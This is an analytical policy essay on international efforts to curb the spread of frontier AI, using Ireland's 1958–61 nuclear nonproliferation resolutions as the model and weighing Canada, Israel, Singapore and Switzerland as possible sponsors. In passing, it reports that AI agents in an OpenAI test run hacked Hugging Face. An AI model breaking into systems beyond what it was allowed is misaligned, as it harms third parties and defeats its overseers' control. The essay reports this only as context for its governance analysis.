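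France's part shows how far the Paris group is from an agreement against the spread of frontier AI. Seven weeks earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports his proposal that countries pool money and computing power to build open-source frontier models together. If the plan worked, every participating country would acquire a frontier model, and open publication would give it to everyone else. Macron also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, so he had some concern for safety. But his objection to depending on two powers resembles France's complaint in 1959 about a nuclear monopoly.

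### What the earlier declarations asked for

Governments had signed broader declarations at the AI summits that began in 2023. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States among the countries that joined a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. The countries agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups to develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons. Aiken had worried about revolutionary groups with nuclear weapons, and on this point the Seoul statement is closer to his argument than the Call is.

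The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 has many more signatories, including the United States and China. But it contains no concrete commitments, according to Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*.

| Declaration | Signatories | Content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Frontier AI could pose severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons | Signed | Did not sign |
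| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Safe and trustworthy AI is essential | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and several private groups | Common evaluation methods and compliance with national standards | Did not sign | Did not sign |

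The table shows that a long list of signatories is easy to get and worth little by itself. Four declarations are too few to establish that the great powers stop signing as soon as a declaration calls for action, and the American government changed between the first and the second.

### The General Assembly

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US draft that dealt mostly with using safe and trustworthy AI for development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Members adopted both by consensus, and neither restricts any AI models.

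In 2025 the Assembly created an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and effects, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss rules for AI. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

The panel gives AI campaigners a body to study the danger, which Ireland asked for in 1958 but never got. Aguirre reports that on the day Norway and Finland launched the Call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. But the panel's job covers AI in general, and nobody has specifically asked it which capabilities would become more dangerous as more states or groups acquired them.

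#### The vote of November 2026

The Assembly's autumn session also included a contested vote on AI governance, separate from those on autonomous weapons. In late November, the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted on a Russian draft limited to non-military uses. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42 abstentions in *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) and adds that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

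In the draft, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI. It would also support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Sputnik emphasises the draft's statements that AI should not become the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies and that developing countries should have more access to it.

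This is nearly the reverse of a nonproliferation text. The draft does not distinguish ordinary AI from the most dangerous models, and a government could consistently want more of the first while restricting the second. But the vote suggests that many governments see concentration as a problem in its own right. In 1960 the newly independent African states mostly voted for the Irish text. A sponsor who now asked the same countries to promise never to build or acquire certain AI models would probably have to offer them something in return, as the NPT's negotiators did in 1967.

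The vote also drew much more opposition than Ireland's resolutions did. No government ever voted against an Irish text, even in 1958 and 1960, when the United States was trying to stop it. The no votes in November may reflect distrust of Russia as much as disagreement about AI, so a different sponsor might do better with the same subject.

### How the United States and China responded

President Trump responded to the calls for international control the day after the Norwegians and Finns published theirs, telling the General Assembly that his country would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added,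 according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The American companies took a different view. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Their support gives the small states an ally in Washington that Aiken lacked. In the 1960s no private firm could have publicly asked for more control of nuclear weapons than the US government wanted.

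The administration preferred to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, their executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026), a critical account, explains that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The Call had asked for independent evaluation and for incident reports that governments would share, and the White House document falls well short on both.

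China has been more open to the UN, and is "not opposed" to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while the United States refuses, much as the Soviet bloc gave up little by voting yes in 1960 while NATO was abstaining. Balakrishnan, speaking in New York the day before his Assembly speech, said that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation for it, and did not intend to miss this one. If he is right, China is unlikely to accept a rule that kept it behind the United States.

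The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a further agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

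These talks help the small states less than the superpowers' declarations of September 1961 helped Ireland. Both declarations were public and mentioned measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, so Irish diplomats could quote them to the superpowers. The "joint guardrails" have no published content. A sponsor could at least point out that the Chinese phrase about human control is almost the same as the one in the Call, and that the incident channel gives two countries part of what the Call proposes for all countries.

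### Where the Call stands beside the Irish texts

The Call addresses a different danger from Aiken's. In the Irish resolutions, "control" meant the power over a weapon that a nuclear state must not give up, while in the Call it means human power over AI systems. A government could therefore give copies of its models to allies without violating the Call, as long as the models stayed under human control. A state that refused to share its models but lost control of them in its own laboratories would violate the Call, even though it had followed Aiken's rule.

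It is most comparable to the Irish draft of October 1958, since it describes a danger and asks states only to explore an institution. It goes further than that draft by mentioning verification and capability thresholds, which begin to define what a rule would cover. It is less developed than Resolution 1380, in which the Assembly at least described the bargain it wanted a committee to consider.

The Call also has less support. Its 20 signatories are about 10 percent of today's 193 UN members, while 46 percent of members voted for Ireland's single paragraph in 1958. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a head of government who signs a public statement has done more than a delegate who raises a hand in a committee. But a signed statement lets other countries stay silent, which Aiken's yearly votes did not. A vote might put less pressure on the United States now than it did then, because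 the United States was willing to vote against the scientific panel almost alone.

#### What a next text would need

A text closer to the Irish model would have to name the capabilities that should not spread, describe what holders and non-holders would each promise, and go to a vote. The following paragraph, adapted from Resolution 1380, is only an illustration of such a text.

> The General Assembly asks the scientific panel to identify AI capabilities that would endanger all states if they spread to more states or to private groups. It also suggests that governments consider whether it is feasible to reach an agreement under which states that have models with these capabilities would not give up control of them, and other states would not build them or acquire control of them.

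Like Resolution 1380, this asks only for a study. Its advantage over the Call is that it would ask the United States and China for something they have partly begun to do for their own reasons, as the American order to Anthropic in June and the Chinese commerce ministry's proposal in October show. Trump objected to foreigners controlling American AI. He would find it harder to describe a rule as a scheme against the United States if it left American models alone and discouraged others from acquiring equivalents, though he might still reject it because it came from the UN.

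The same change would lose support elsewhere. Many of the 79 governments that voted for the Russian draft want AI to be more widely available, and France wants frontier models of its own. Norway and Finland seem to have anticipated this, since they promised that stronger oversight would not make the benefits of AI more unequal between countries. To keep that promise, a sponsor could limit the list to a few capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and guarantee everyone access to models without them. The guarantee would be hard to write for models with both harmful and useful abilities.

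Sponsors could try out a draft in several places in 2027, including Britain's G20 presidency and an AI summit that Switzerland intends to host in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council announced the summit in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). A summit usually ends in a declaration that governments may sign or ignore. To get a recorded vote, the sponsors would have to take their text to the General Assembly, as Ireland did.

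## Whether Canada, Israel, Singapore or Switzerland could play Ireland's part

To get a recorded vote on an AI rule, a government would have to draft a text, take it to the General Assembly and bring it back if it failed. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland all have strong AI researchers but no company that trains models at the frontier. The table rates them on six of the conditions that helped Ireland. The ratings are rough judgements, especially for Israel and Switzerland. Neither signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch, so their ratings are based mostly on their conduct on other subjects.

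| Condition | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the holders' alliances | Weak: founding member of NATO, 1949 | Weak: $3.8 billion a year in US military aid under a 2016 agreement | Fair: no alliance treaty, but in 2019 it extended US use of its bases to 2035 | Strong: neutral since 1815 |
| Trusted by the United States and China | Weak with China, which detained two Canadians from 2018 to 2021 | Weak with China: cancelled a sale of radar aircraft in 2000 under US pressure | Strong: brought American and Chinese AI safety researchers together in 2025 | Strong: hosted US–China trade talks in May 2025 |
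| Needs no exemption | Doubtful: Cohere was training general-purpose models in 2026, though below the frontier | Weak: voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026 | Doubtful: a chip-trading centre, where prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 over servers that may have held restricted chips | Doubtful: public institutes released an open-weight model, Apertus, in September 2025 |
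| A senior politician who stays | Weak: six foreign ministers from 2015 to 2025 | Weak: five new foreign ministers from 2020 to 2024 | Strong: Vivian Balakrishnan, foreign minister since 2015 | Fair: Ignazio Cassis took office in 2017 and was still there in 2025 |
| Will bear the cost | Doubtful: dropped a tax on technology firms in June 2025 under US pressure | Only for its own security: fought the US-backed Iran deal in 2015 | Fair: voted to deplore the US invasion of Grenada in 1983 | Doubtful: made concessions in November 2025 to reduce a 39 percent US tariff |
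| Skilled drafters | Strong: led the mine ban, 1996–97 | Fair: helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 | Strong: chaired the talks that produced the High Seas Treaty in 2023 | Strong: a Swiss official chaired the talks on the same AI convention |

Israel is the least likely sponsor. It is a nuclear-armed state that never joined the NPT, so many governments would not take seriously a nonproliferation rule it proposed. It also has military uses of AI to protect.

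Canada is the most ambitious of the four. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney called on middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than a superpower, to band together, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage*. Canada has also worked both with the United States and independently of it. It co-sponsored the Western draft that Aiken tried to amend in 1958, but voted for his resolution in 1960 against American wishes. Today it depends heavily on American trade. It dropped its technology tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025. China could therefore easily treat a Canadian text as an American one.

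Singapore meets most of the conditions. Its foreign minister, Balakrishnan, has held the post for about as long as Aiken had in his second term when Aiken signed the NPT. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so Balakrishnan has less to fear from attacks in parliament like those Aiken faced. Singapore has also avoided treaties that require holders to give up their weapons. It abstained on the nuclear ban and never joined the mine ban, which might reassure the United States and China about a rule that let them keep their models. But in December 2025 Singapore joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and rely less on China. Its chip trade also gives it a reason to want loose rules on hardware.

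Switzerland has the best precedent. In 2006 it began working with the Red Cross on private military companies, and in 2008 seventeen states, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document, which sets out what governments should do about such firms. Private companies also control most frontier AI, but the document largely restated existing law, and an AI nonproliferation rule would be new. Swiss diplomats also tend to host and chair negotiations, as they did on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Sponsoring a rule means proposing things that some governments dislike, which is hard for a chair who has to be acceptable to everyone.

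*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI, technologically capable states can mediate between them and certify what each is doing. Singapore and Switzerland would both suit this role, but there has to be a rule before anyone can certify compliance with it. If they sponsored a rule together, Switzerland's neutrality would partly offset Singapore's ties to Washington, and Singapore could supply a minister who keeps returning to press for it.

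### Is AI talent a help or a hindrance?

Ireland had no means of building a bomb, so Aiken was asking other countries to make a sacrifice. A state with AI talent that proposed an AI nonproliferation norm would have to make the sacrifice itself.

Aiken argued that restraint earns prestige. If he was right, a Canadian promise not to build dangerous models would carry more weight than an Irish promise not to build a bomb, because Canada would be giving something up.

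The opposing argument is that Canada would give up more through restraint than Ireland did, so companies and universities would lobby against it, and a later government might abandon it. Other countries would also look for a hidden advantage, because a sponsor close to the frontier could set the limit just above the level its own best company had reached. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places Canada's Cohere below the frontier threshold in Californian law, which is 10²⁶ training operations. If Canada proposed a ban above that level, Cohere would lose nothing at first, and rivals in other non-holder states could never get far ahead of it.

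Switzerland has a similar problem with its Apertus model. Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six times the model's size times the amount of text it learned from. That is far below California's threshold but six times the maximum in the MIRI draft treaty. A Swiss sponsor would therefore have an interest in where the limit was set, which Ireland never had.

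According to both arguments, a state with AI talent gives up more through restraint than a state without it. They differ on whether other governments would see that sacrifice as proof of sincerity, and on whether the sponsoring state would maintain its restraint.

For AI, the prestige argument has a weakness that Aiken did not have to consider, because talent alone does not enable a country to build a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues think no country in Canada's position could sustain this spending alone without something like a war economy. The CIA expected that Sweden could have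 a bomb by 1961, so Sweden had more to renounce than Canada does now. A Canadian promise would also cover only laboratories in Canada, not Canadian researchers working in California, and it might lead more researchers to move there.

Nuclear history gives the prestige argument little support. Sweden's scientific ability gave it a reason to stay quiet in 1958, because it had not yet decided whether to build a bomb. In July of that year, two months before Aiken's first speech, the Swiss government declared that its army should have nuclear weapons. Sweden later brought expertise to the treaty talks in Geneva but failed to get a test ban or a halt to the production of weapons material. Mexico, which had less technical authority, got several changes into the treaty. There is no clear sign that any government accepted the NPT because a capable country had already forgone the bomb.

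So the incentive argument looks stronger, at least for explaining which states stay silent. A better test would be for one of these states to bind itself first. Canada, for example, could forbid anyone on its territory, including Cohere, to train or publish a model with certain dangerous capabilities, and only then ask others to follow. If other governments cited the Canadian law when they adopted their own, that would support Aiken. If AI companies left and foreign negotiators mainly asked what Canada hoped to gain, that would support the sceptics. Officials' private papers would be the best evidence, as they are for 1958 to 1961, but they would probably stay secret for decades.

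No government seems to have tried anything close to this. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European Union legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. Existing prohibitions address the uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, which a nonproliferation rule would have to cover.

### Building a frontier model together

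These states could also build frontier AI jointly, an option Ireland lacked. In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher and prominent voice on AI safety, is a co-author.

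They argue that a country without frontier models can rely on American or Chinese ones, but the supplier can then restrict the service or demand better terms of trade. If the country avoids those models, its economy and armed forces fall behind.

The American order of June 2026 against foreign use of Anthropic's models strengthened the argument about dependency. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. These partners had no say in the order or its reversal.

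According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, so a French researcher at a Californian company counts towards the 87. The sample is drawn from people who list "machine learning" as an interest on Google Scholar, and citation counts favour older work over the skills needed to train a large model today. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many researchers a joint project could invite home than of how many would accept.

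Computing power is a bigger problem. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7 percent of the American total. According to the memo, existing and planned data centres should be enough for a frontier model within a few years, but keeping up would probably take much more investment. In an interview, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, put the cost of a joint effort by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. The project would also run on chips from American companies, at least at first, so it would need American goodwill.

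Countries can reduce their dependence more cheaply than by building frontier models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns countries against building their own models "at all costs" and recommends combining less advanced domestic models with import deals from several suppliers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers could lead is the one to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. Either course would be easier to reconcile with a nonproliferation rule than a new frontier project.

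#### Can a state pursue both?

A joint project conflicts directly with an Irish-style rule, under which countries without the listed models would refrain from building them. The Multilateral Force, the planned NATO fleet, raised a similar question, which the NPT settled by banning transfers to any recipient. An AI rule based on that ban would have to treat a joint project as a new holder of the models.

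The partners could finish their model before the rule's cut-off date, as China tested its bomb before the date in the NPT. But if Canada or Switzerland did this while sponsoring the rule, other countries would distrust its motives and hurry to do the same. The partners could also promise that their model would lack the listed capabilities. That promise would be hard to keep, because the memo calls for strong general reasoning and planning, and a model that is good at both may also be good at hacking.

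The memo leaves open whether the partners would license their models, run them centrally or publish them. Publishing a listed model would be the clearest breach of the rule. The authors also count it as an advantage that a project with many members would find it harder than a single country to withhold technology, but this is a drawback for nonproliferation.

The most workable combination is to use the project as a bargaining threat. Middle powers could offer not to build listed models if the United States and China guaranteed them access to safe ones, much as non-nuclear states got a promise of civilian technology in the NPT. Ireland had no such threat to make. But the United States and China would have little reason to accept unless the partners had already committed enough money and computing power to make the threat believable, and by then the partners' own companies and officials would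 want to finish the model.

### How much influence smaller states have

Many writers doubt that smaller states can do much about AI. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues that middle powers are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Atlantic Council essay calls cooperation among middle powers an aspiration, not an achievable reality. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, thinks they lack the shared ideology to hold a coalition together.

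The usual reply is that middle powers can keep some influence by acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, wants small groups of countries to combine complementary strengths instead of seeking independence. The research group Forethought takes a harder line and thinks America's allies should be willing to turn to China if the United States does not give them enough access to AI for their security.

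Much of this debate is about whether middle powers can form a bloc or keep up economically, but a sponsor needs less than that. Ireland had no bloc behind it and relied on American protection, yet the United States could never comfortably vote against its resolutions. The Soviet bloc and the Western allies supported the 1961 text for different reasons, so Dye's objection about ideology does little damage to the case for an Irish-style campaign.

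Rachman's point about dependence is more serious. In 1960 the United States could press its allies through NATO, but Ireland was not a member. Today the United States could press the sponsor of an AI proposal by limiting that country's access to models or chips. The American chip rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025 would have capped exports to Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, though not to Canada. There is no public evidence that the United States has threatened to limit a government's access over a UN proposal, but a foreign minister would have to consider the possibility.

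Winter-Levy recommends that countries protect themselves by holding a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace. A chokepoint would be most useful if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed well ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would have the most reason to restrict access. None of the four candidates has one comparable to Taiwan's chip factories or the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. A sponsor could recruit the Netherlands, which signed the September Call, but the Dutch would risk their largest technology company's business if they used the machines as leverage.

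Some governments may prefer to choose a side. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies that give a country some say over the AI it uses. One option it describes is to commit fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This could be sensible for a small economy, but the country would lose the independence that made Ireland useful.

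Schwab and colleagues see a more modest role for states without frontier developers. They think these states cannot, acting alone, write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but can build systems to support such treaties, such as tests and incident reporting. Even these systems need work, since only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on their findings. They also report Leicht's objection that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. This objection applies less to an Irish-style rule than to most proposals, because the rule would leave American models under American control, though it would limit what American companies could publish.

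### Less time than Ireland had

The NPT opened for signature almost ten years after Ireland's first draft. A campaign that began in 2027 and took as long would end in late 2036. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that many experts expected AI to surpass humans in general within five to ten years, although they called such forecasts highly uncertain.

A long campaign is harder still because training a model to a given capability takes less computation each year. If the requirement keeps falling by two-thirds annually, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, the time Ireland needed to get from its first draft to the Irish Resolution. In ten years it would take 1.7 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100 chips could do in little more than a day. The trend may well slow, but even if the requirement only halved each year, it would fall about a thousandfold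 in ten years, and a treaty on computing power would have to cover far more machines than its sponsors had planned for.

Yearly resolutions suited nuclear weapons better than they would suit AI, which changes faster. Aiken learned from each vote which words a government disliked, and he had a year to change them while the bomb remained much the same. Open-weight AI models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a capability that only a few companies had during one autumn's debate could be free to download well before the next. By the second vote, a list of dangerous models would be out of date, and a list of capabilities might describe things that anyone could already do.

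A sponsor could save time in several ways. It could show the text to the main governments months before submitting it, as Ireland did only in 1961. It would not have to wait for the General Assembly's autumn session, since the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one that July. The text could also let a scientific panel update the list of capabilities, so governments would not have to renegotiate it each year, though the great powers might object to giving a panel that much authority.

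With so little time, temporary restraint may be more useful than a call for a treaty. Aiken put a time limit on his 1958 amendments partly to attract support, and the Dutch objected when his 1960 resolution had none. For AI, holders could promise not to publish or transfer models with any of a few listed capabilities for twelve months, and renew the promise if others kept to it. The nuclear powers similarly stopped testing in 1958 through separate announcements, without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union ended it. An AI pause of that length could be valuable, but it would be just as easy to break.

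A crisis could also speed up agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments already have institutions to build on. When China tested its bomb in October 1964, the negotiators in Geneva already had an Irish text to argue about. A Singaporean or Swiss text written before an AI crisis could be useful in the same way, even if its first vote went badly.
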